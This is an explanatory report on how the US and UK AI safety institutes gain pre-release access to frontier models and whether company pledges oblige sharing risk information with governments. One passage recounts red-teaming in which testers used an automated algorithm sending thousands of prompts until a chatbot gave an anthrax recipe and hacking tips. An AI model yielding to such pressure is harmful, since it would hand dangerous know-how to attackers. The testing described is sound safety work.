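# Early Model Access for the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and the Pledges to Share Risk Information with Governments

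## The pledges, the two institutes and the order of events

In 2023 and 2024 the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) made several public promises to governments, including one to share information about the risks of their models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. The United States and the United Kingdom also each founded an AI safety institute in those years, and some of the companies began to let the institutes test new models before releasing them to the public. US officials soon linked the testing to the promises. In August 2024 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced test agreements with two companies. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the NIST announcement, described the tests as building on the companies' voluntary commitments.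 But does letting a government test a model fulfill a promise to share risk information?

Risk information covers anything known about a model's dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, misuse and incidents, whether the company or an outside tester found it. Testing a model can show a government that it gives usable help with hacking, but not that the company's own staff got a worse result a month earlier or that a customer has already used it in an attack. A company can therefore give a government access to its model and still keep most of what it knows to itself.

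### Three voluntary pledges

The White House commitments are eight promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made on 21 July 2023, under President Biden. Nine more companies joined later. The law firm Jones Day describes the commitments as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The US privacy group EPIC, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), listed pre-deployment security testing as the first commitment and sharing risk management information as the second, so the two were separate promises from the start.

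The Bletchley testing plan came out of a summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. On 2 November 2023, ten countries and the European Union met leaders of AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would ensure that outsiders tested the most advanced ("frontier") models before and after release, and would plan to share the outcomes with other countries where a model was due to be released. A chair's statement summarises a meeting and has no legal force.

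The Seoul commitments were made at the next summit, on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and others joined by February 2025. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold. These promises are voluntary too. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

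### What testing a model involves

Model access is permission for an outside tester to query or examine a model. In the most limited form, the tester sends requests to the same product that customers will get. Deeper access might include a version with its safeguards switched off, or a look at the model's internal workings. Companies that truthfully say they "gave access" can therefore have provided very different levels of it.

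Pre-deployment testing is testing before a model's public release. The company may use the model internally before releasing it, sometimes for months, so a pre-deployment test can come after the company has started using the model for real work.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to decline certain requests or filtering what users type and what the model returns. Testers play the attacker and try to get around them, which is called red-teaming. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at the UK institute in which four experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot declined, so the team ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same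 team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back, so much of the new risk information in this exchange goes from the government to the company.

*Our First Year*, a review of the UK institute's work by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, describes two testing methods besides red-teaming. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to gauge quickly what it can do. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, people such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and the institute measures whether the AI helped them. Benchmarks and uplift studies mostly measure capability, while red-teaming can also show how well the safeguards hold. A government would want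 to know both, because a model's capabilities don't show how well it is guarded.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document a company publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anyone can read it, so a government that learns of a risk from a system card learns of it at the same time as the public. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, normally without legal force. The US institute's agreements with companies take this form, as does its partnership with the UK institute.

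### Two institutes that have to ask

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, and his government published the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), on the day of the Bletchley testing plan. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had set up earlier that year, and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it has no responsibility for release decisions, and that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. The government also acknowledged that the work would depend on access to the companies' systems, and wrote only that it would "seek" such access.

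A year later Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model and that its tests are not "government safety certificates". They also reported a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards giving it the power and independence it needed. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute still had no regulatory power and that its researchers received no information about how the top models are trained.

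The US institute dates from the same week. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* recounts that Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, following Biden's executive order on AI. It sits inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. It too works through voluntary agreements, beginning with those that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. When the Commerce Department restated the institute's mission in 2025, it listed six tasks, none of which included the power to demand a model or stop a release.

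The US institute is much smaller than its UK counterpart, even though most of the leading developers are based in the US. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put the US institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. The New York Times reported that the UK institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money. If the Associated Press ratio is right, that sum must cover about six years.

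### The partnership of April 2024

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, before the US institute made either of its agreements with companies. According to the UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, and to explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a modest target, because such a model can be studied without early access from its developer.

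By November 2024, Ilott and Leung had reported several joint testing exercises with the US government, and the US institute had said it would work closely with its UK partner when giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements. NIST's announcements also include a joint pre-deployment test by the two institutes.

The clause on information matters most for the pledges. The institutes intended to share information across the breadth of their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A company could therefore use its contract with one institute to limit what that institute may tell the other. Even with the partnership in force, information that a company gives the UK institute may not reach the US institute.

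### New names and a new chain of command

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" in 2025. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change to Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would add a criminal misuse team that worked with the Home Office. He also said its work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Kyle presented these as the priorities the team had always had. This slightly overstated the continuity, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects the institute would probably evaluate. The narrowing was also incomplete, as the institute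 published a study later in 2025 showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The new mission prioritised "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also added tasks that had little to do with the safety of American models, such as assessing adversaries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* nonetheless judged CAISI's primary role to be more or less the same. That seems right for access to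 models, since voluntary agreements and evaluations both survived.

In April 2026 the White House asked the institute's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June the same newspaper reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

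In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by 12 October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI".

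It is not entirely clear who directs the institute. Formally, it reports through NIST to the Commerce Department. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The AP cited two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. An earlier report makes the account more credible. On 12 October the news site The Information, as relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, cited a White House official on a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. The two accounts differ on whether staff would move to the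 White House or only report to it, but both describe closer White House oversight of the institute.

Critics told the Associated Press that findings might now be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither outcome has been documented yet. The AP's statement that the institute has stopped publishing its research is too broad, since NIST has announced guidance on handling incidents that the institute produced under its newest name. Either way, the change matters to a company deciding what to disclose, because the information went to civilian scientists at a standards agency in 2024 and by late 2026 might also go to the president's own staff, who could have other uses for it.

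### Order of events

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- 1–2 November 2023: Harris announces the US institute; the UK publishes its institute's founding paper and the Bletchley testing plan.
- 1 April 2024: The UK and US governments sign the partnership between their institutes.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments.
- 29 August 2024: The US institute announces its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
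- 14 February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The US institute becomes CAISI.
- April 2026: Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from the public; the UK institute tests it and publishes findings within a week.
- June 2026: News breaks that White House officials have told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments.
- July 2026: CAISI's director resigns, and the head of NIST takes over as acting director.
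- By 12 October 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports the request that CAISSI officials report informally to the White House.

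## What each pledge says about telling governments

NIST presented its test agreements as building on the companies' voluntary commitments. Whether the tests could fulfill those commitments depends on the commitments' wording, which is short and quite loose about sharing information. The governments' own summaries at the White House and Bletchley also made the promises sound firmer than they were.

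### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains eight commitments, each with a heading and a paragraph of detail. In the heading of commitment 2, the companies say they will "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities (emergent ones appear in a model without its developers having planned them) and attempts to circumvent safeguards. These subjects cover most of what a government would want to know about a new model. But the companies promise only to make an effort, and the heading sets no date for sharing to begin.

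The paragraph below the heading is narrower. The companies commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices. They say the forum "can facilitate" sharing information about new capabilities and threats, but they don't commit to using it that way. The paragraph mentions governments only in its final sentence, where the companies say they will "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, "as appropriate". The companies don't specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice each company does. A company could plausibly claim to have kept its word if it joined an industry body, attended its meetings and told governments nothing it had not already published.

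It is debatable whether the heading is a promise in its own right. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies on separate indicators for sharing information with governments and for joining a forum. That separation makes sense only if the heading asks for something beyond the forum. The White House's fact sheet, preserved in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also supports this reading. In it, the companies "commit to sharing information" with industry, governments and others, with no "work toward" in front. However, the fact sheet is a public summary, so where it is firmer than the full text, the full text is better evidence of what the companies accepted.

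The companies "intend" to keep the commitments in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The commitments have no expiry date and are not tied to a particular president, so by their own terms they did not end with the change of administration in 2025. The clause does not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether they cover the same issues.

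Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an early candidate for regulation that would end the information pledge. According to TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023), the order required companies to notify the federal government when training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. If the order had counted as regulation on the same issues, the pledge would have lapsed within months, and no agreed clause would have revived it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But NIST was still citing the commitments in August 2024, so the US government evidently considered them in force.

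A separate scope clause limits some commitments to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and commitment 2, the information pledge, mentions none. That pledge therefore seems to cover older models too, which is sensible, since people keep finding new ways to misuse a model long after its release.

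The companies that joined in September 2023 accepted a slightly weaker version. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the forum can facilitate information sharing only in ways consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company bound by a confidentiality clause with a business customer could cite this as a reason not to disclose an incident involving that customer.

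### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul text, which has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. In the preamble, the companies affirm a list of current best practices, including "to work toward information sharing". The phrase comes almost unchanged from the White House heading, but it no longer specifies with whom companies should share information or about what.

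Paragraph VII is much more specific. The companies will be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, which cover risk assessment, risk thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They "should still share" these details with "trusted actors", including their home governments or an appointed body, "as appropriate".

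The word "still" means that commercial sensitivity can be a reason not to publish something but is not in itself a reason to keep it from a government. But the companies used "should" in this sentence, which reads as a recommendation, after using "will" for public transparency. "As appropriate" again leaves the decision with the company. The sentence also sets no deadline, so a company that briefed its government six months after a release would not clearly have broken it.

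The text does not define "trusted actors". It gives home governments as one example, so an independent testing organisation or a foreign institute could also qualify if the company trusts it. It defines "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Nine of the original sixteen companies have their headquarters in the United States and none in the United Kingdom. The UK co-hosted the summit but is therefore not the home government of any of them, unless Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, is counted separately from its parent.

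A US company that gives the UK institute access to a model can reasonably say that it has worked with a trusted actor, but it has not thereby told its home government anything. If it later stops giving the UK access, it breaks no promise made in Seoul. This situation arose in September 2026, when, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing before release, although it gave access to similar US organisations. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier models, which the Seoul text allows.

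Three other paragraphs mention governments. Under paragraph I, companies must assess a model's risks before deploying it and should consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent testers, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The last phrase could cover the UK institute, because the US government could name it as a suitable tester of American models. Under paragraph II, companies should define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, using input from trusted actors, including home governments, and following relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. A government could give such input without learning how close any model came to a threshold. Under paragraph VIII, companies will explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involved no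 government would only have to say so.

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text commits companies to giving a government access to a model. The closest commitment in the White House text is commitment 1, on internal and external red-teaming. Companies agree to draw on "independent domain experts", but they can pick the experts themselves and need not include any government. Paragraph I of the Seoul text covers what companies should do with a government's test results, but does not commit them to making such tests possible.

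### What the companies promised at Bletchley

The idea that companies owe governments early access to their models comes from the Bletchley summit. When several companies released models in 2024 without a prior test by the UK institute, critics accused them of breaking their word. The accusation is hard to judge because there is little record of what the companies had said.

The main document is the chair's statement on safety testing. The UK government listed ten companies and company divisions as taking part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participating governments were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the US and the UK. In the statement, developers accept a responsibility to devise and carry out safety testing. Governments recognise "their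 increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place, but only for models "developed within their countries", which for most of the listed companies would mean the United States. The only qualification is that countries where a model is deployed keep their existing powers to protect their citizens. No company commits to giving its models to the UK institute or any other named body.

British officials nonetheless described something more definite on the same day. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) goes further than the testing statement. It records that the companies agreed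 to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that the UK "welcomed commitments" from companies present to work with its institute to allow testing before deployment. A week later the science and technology department repeated both claims in a written statement to Parliament, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The British government claimed publicly at least three times that companies had promised to work with the UK on access, but it did not publish the commitments it was welcoming. Its press release on the plan, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), includes supportive quotes from two chief executives, neither of whom mentioned access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launched, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely"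 with it.

Press reports at the time differed on what kind of agreement had been reached. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that the companies signed a "legally non-binding" deal to let the UK government test their latest models. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* described an agreement only "on the principle" that models should undergo rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Inquirer's account is closest to the published statement, which has no signatures and mostly records what the participants recognised and acknowledged.

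TIME reported that in June 2023 Sunak had announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for safety purposes. In November he did not explain whether or how the new agreement differed from the June one. He also did not specify whether governments would receive the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or only be able to send the models requests. The June wording is also ambiguous, because a company could give "priority" access no earlier than the day of release.

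Later accounts have not settled which companies made the promise. *Safety first?*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, states as fact that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the summit to give the UK institute pre-release access. That is four companies, compared with three in June and an unspecified number of "companies in attendance" in the official summary. The mismatch suggests that these accounts do not rely on a single text.

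The main evidence that the companies promised access is the government's repeated claims. Sunak is unlikely to have invented an agreement that he announced with the companies' leaders present, and a company that thought he had overstated it could have corrected him. But there is no text of the promise, Sunak had an obvious interest in a successful summit, and a company might have stayed silent to avoid embarrassing its host. The Seoul summit six months later adds some reason for doubt. The UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on the Bletchley agreements, so Seoul was a natural occasion to put a promise of access into writing, but none of the eight paragraphs the companies agreed to there contains one.

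The most likely explanation is that some companies gave the British government spoken assurances of cooperation, and that the two sides never agreed which models would be covered or how early and how deep the access would be. A company that then released a model without a UK test may have disappointed a reasonable expectation, but nobody can show that it broke a specific commitment. The arrangement was still informal in October 2026, when The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described the institute's access as based on voluntary agreements with developers. Asked about that access, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

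### Three readings of the promise to share information

The Bletchley testing plan's only clause on sharing results applies to governments, which plan to share them with one another. The companies' promise to share information therefore has to come from the White House and Seoul texts. That promise has a weak, a middle and a strong reading.

On the weak reading, a company has to join a forum where it can work on standards with others, and talk to governments when it sees fit. This is the literal content of the paragraph under White House commitment 2. Compliance is easy to verify and requires very little of the company. But this reading makes the commitment's heading almost pointless, since companies can develop shared standards without telling anyone about a particular dangerous capability.

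The middle reading requires a company to give a government risk information that is not public. The White House heading supports this reading because it names governments and the kinds of risk, and paragraph VII of the Seoul text supports it because it sets out what should happen to details that a company doesn't publish. A company could meet this standard by reporting a serious misuse case to its home government, even if the model involved had been on sale for a year.

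On the strong reading, a company must give governments its own findings before it releases the model. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) comes close to this view. Starting from paragraph VII, it argues for sharing sensitive information with trusted actors before deployment, including information about "precursory" components, which are partial skills that could later develop into a more dangerous capability. The text gives this argument some support, since paragraph I obliges companies to assess risks before deployment and the findings should therefore exist by then. A warning is also most useful while the release can still change. But neither pledge sets that deadline, and the paper itself presents such sharing as something that has yet to be done.

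*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which says the information shared with government authorities may include the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of its evaluations, and plans for reducing the risk. This list is nearly complete, but the developer only "aims to" share the information, and only if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The study scored this part of the framework at 50% because the language was vague.

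The middle reading fits the two texts best. The weak one leaves out the heading of commitment 2 and most of paragraph VII, while the strong one adds a deadline that the companies did not accept. The strong reading is the most useful for protecting the public, though, and a company that met it would also have met the middle one.

### Five questions to ask of any disclosure

To tell which reading a company has satisfied, one needs the answers to five questions:

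- Who receives the information? It could be the home government, a foreign institute or a forum of competitors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that different government bodies may be suited to different types of information, and names both the US institute and the White House's science and technology office as possible recipients.
- What does the company hand over? A connection to the model, a summary of test results and the full results with the methods behind them are very different things to receive.
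- When does it do so? A government that learns of a risk before release can still ask for a change. Afterwards it can mostly prepare for the consequences.
- Which models does this cover? The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company may share information about its flagship model but not about a cheaper version or one that it uses only internally.
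- Who can check? When a company shares information in confidence, the public sees neither the information nor whether the company sent it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, raised the general problem in the UK government's Bletchley press release, where he said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### A hypothetical case: ten days of access

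Suppose a US company plans to release a model on 1 June. In April, its staff find that the model, after long coaching, can plan a break-in to a corporate network. For ten days in May, the company lets the US institute send requests to the model and read the answers, but shares none of its own test results. The institute's testers don't discover that the model can plan the break-in, but they find a way around the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons and tell the company.

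On the weak reading, the company has kept its promise if it has joined a forum. The ten days count as engagement with a government, but the company could have skipped them without breaking its promise.

The middle reading is harder to apply. The company can point out that the institute knows about a weakness in the safeguards that the public doesn't, and learned of it only through the access. A critic would answer that the institute found the weakness through its own work, while the company withheld what it already knew. The critic has the better argument, because the companies promised to share information and paragraph VII covers details they already hold, so the company has at best partly kept the promise.

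On the strong reading, the company has failed to keep its pledge. The timing and recipient were right, but the company never shared the April finding externally.

If the company had given the UK institute the same ten days, it would also have told its home government nothing directly. The UK institute might have passed the chemical weapons finding to Washington through its partnership with the US institute, if the company's contract with the UK allowed it.

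Suppose instead that the company gives the US institute no access but sends it a written report of the April results two weeks before release. This would satisfy the strong reading, at least for that finding. But the institute would have to trust that the report was accurate and complete. If it also had ten days of access, its testers could try to reproduce the break-in themselves.

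## The US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and their later extension

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to sign agreements giving the US institute access to their models. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, and NIST announced both on 29 August 2024. NIST has kept the memoranda confidential, so its announcement is the main evidence of their terms.

### What each side was to receive

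Under the memoranda, the institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

This access mostly gives the government a chance to learn whatever the testers can discover about a company's model. Access after release may add less than it seems to, since anyone can use a released product. It is useful mainly if the testers can do things that customers can't, such as switching off the safeguards, and NIST did not specify whether they could.

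In return, the company gets an expert assessment of its model, which it can act on before release if the feedback arrives early enough. The joint research should also give the institute practice in testing the newest models and give the company methods it can reuse.

The announcement doesn't mention the companies' own test results, or incidents and misuse they discover. The memoranda might still cover these, but an agency that wanted to show the companies keeping their promise to share information would probably have said so. Or the institute may have seen no need to ask for test results that Biden's executive order already required from some companies. If so, the arrangement lost an important part when Trump revoked the order, because this ended the reporting duty while the agreements continued.

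NIST linked the tests to both the executive order and the White House commitments but did not specify which of the eight commitments it meant. Government testing fits commitment 1, on red-teaming, much better than commitment 2, on information sharing. The link is therefore good evidence that the US government saw the tests as following from the White House commitments, but weak evidence that it considered the information-sharing pledge fulfilled. The agreements do involve the right recipient under the Seoul commitments, since the United States is the home government of both companies.

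### How the companies described the agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was happy to have agreed to "pre-release testing of our future models", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. This sounds broader than NIST's version, because Altman left out the word "major". He also thought it important that testing happen "at a national level". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial proposal in California. Altman may therefore have been arguing, in part, that the states should leave the matter to the federal government.

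Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the collaboration as a way to use the institute's expertise to test models before wide deployment. Both men spoke about testing, and neither presented the agreement as a way for his company to report what it already knew.

### What NIST left open

NIST did not define a "major" model. In one year a company might release a flagship model, a cheaper version and several updates, any of which could introduce a new risk. If the company decides which of these are major, it controls which ones the institute gets access to.

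The announcement sets no minimum period of access before release. Access granted the day before would count as "prior to" release but would leave time for little more than automated benchmarks. A human uplift study takes much longer, and the company then needs time to act on the result.

The kind of access is just as uncertain. The memoranda may specify it, or the institute and the companies may have settled it separately for each model. NIST said each memorandum established "the framework" for access, which fits either possibility.

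It is also unclear what happens if the institute finds something alarming. The announcement mentions only feedback on "potential safety improvements". The institute has no power to stop a release, so a company could apparently disagree with the feedback and release the model on schedule. NIST did not say whether the institute would then warn another agency or the public.

### The signatories without an agreement

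At the end of 2024, fourteen of the sixteen companies that had made the White House commitments had no announced agreement with the US institute. Five were among the original seven: Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. The other nine had joined later: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

None of the fourteen seems to have given a public reason. They were not obliged to give one, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text commits a company to giving a government access. It is unknown how many the institute had asked. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the first two agreements "just the start", which suggests she wanted more. The lack of agreements mattered most at Google and Meta, whose models competed directly with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

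### The renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

The next public change came on 5 May 2026, almost a year after the institute became CAISI, when NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google and Microsoft were original signatories of the White House commitments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not made those commitments but had agreed to the Seoul ones.

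In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had published in July 2025. NIST did not say when the renegotiation took place or which clauses changed. The plan gives some idea of the direction of the changes. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the plan directs CAISI to lead assessments of models related to national security.

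Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and that two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. The agreement's survival suggests that both sides valued it, but a company in that position may also find it hard to refuse even a voluntary request from the government.

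The new signatories gave little explanation of their own. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complemented the company's internal testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Google declined to comment further.

### What the 2026 announcement added

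NIST wrote in 2026 that the agreements "support information-sharing", a phrase it had not used in 2024. This is the closest either announcement comes to White House commitment 2, but NIST did not specify who would share what with whom. In the same sentence, NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding of AI capabilities within government, so information probably flows both ways. However, the government's understanding could come entirely from its own tests, and "support" might mean only that companies have a channel they can choose to use.

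According to NIST's announcement, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. When an ordinary model declines to plan a cyber-attack, a tester can't easily tell whether it is unable to help or only trained to refuse. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure what the model is capable of, which is roughly what an attacker would gain by getting around them. "Frequently" allows for exceptions, and NIST did not name the companies or the models.

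The agreements now also support testing in classified environments. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had assigned CAISI to lead "unclassified" evaluations, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. Classified testing lets evaluators use questions about weapons that are too sensitive for an ordinary office network. But the results may also be classified, which might prevent the institute from fully explaining to the company's engineers what went wrong.

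Evaluators from other parts of government may also take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to work on national security concerns. A company that gives CAISI access may therefore be showing its model to a much larger part of the government. This brings more expertise to the testing and gets any warning to more of the officials who could act on it, but a company worried about its secrets might offer less access.

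NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not break the figure down by company or by whether the test came before or after release, so readers cannot calculate what share of the major releases CAISI had tested before release.

NIST's 2026 announcement, unlike its 2024 one, did not mention the UK institute or link the tests to the White House commitments. Leaving out the UK institute doesn't prove that the two institutes had stopped working together. The omission of the commitments is more significant, because NIST now justified the tests by national security and international competition. A company could sign on those grounds without accepting that its 2023 promises created any obligation to the government.

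Without the text of the old and new agreements, it is hard to know how much the terms changed. The sentence about reduced safeguards describes something developers were already doing, perhaps since 2024, so NIST may just have described the arrangement more fully the second time.

### Meta and the limits of "voluntary"

Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it concluded in May 2026 that every major US frontier laboratory now took part. On 23 June The New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for review, and that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to do so. Meta, which had launched its Muse Spark model in April, replied that it was "working through the details", which it did not specify, and hoped to sign soon, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. No signed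 agreement appears to have been announced by early December, and NIST does not seem to have announced any other new signatories.

In mid-June the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* reported that Anthropic blocked everyone's access to make sure it complied. The White House later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). No public evidence shows that CAISI's tests prompted either step, but a company deciding how much to show the institute would now have to consider that other parts of the government were willing to restrict a model.

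### The White House framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could submit their most advanced models to the government before release. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, had alarmed officials that spring. In early May the administration was considering a mandatory review, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump then called off a first planned signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

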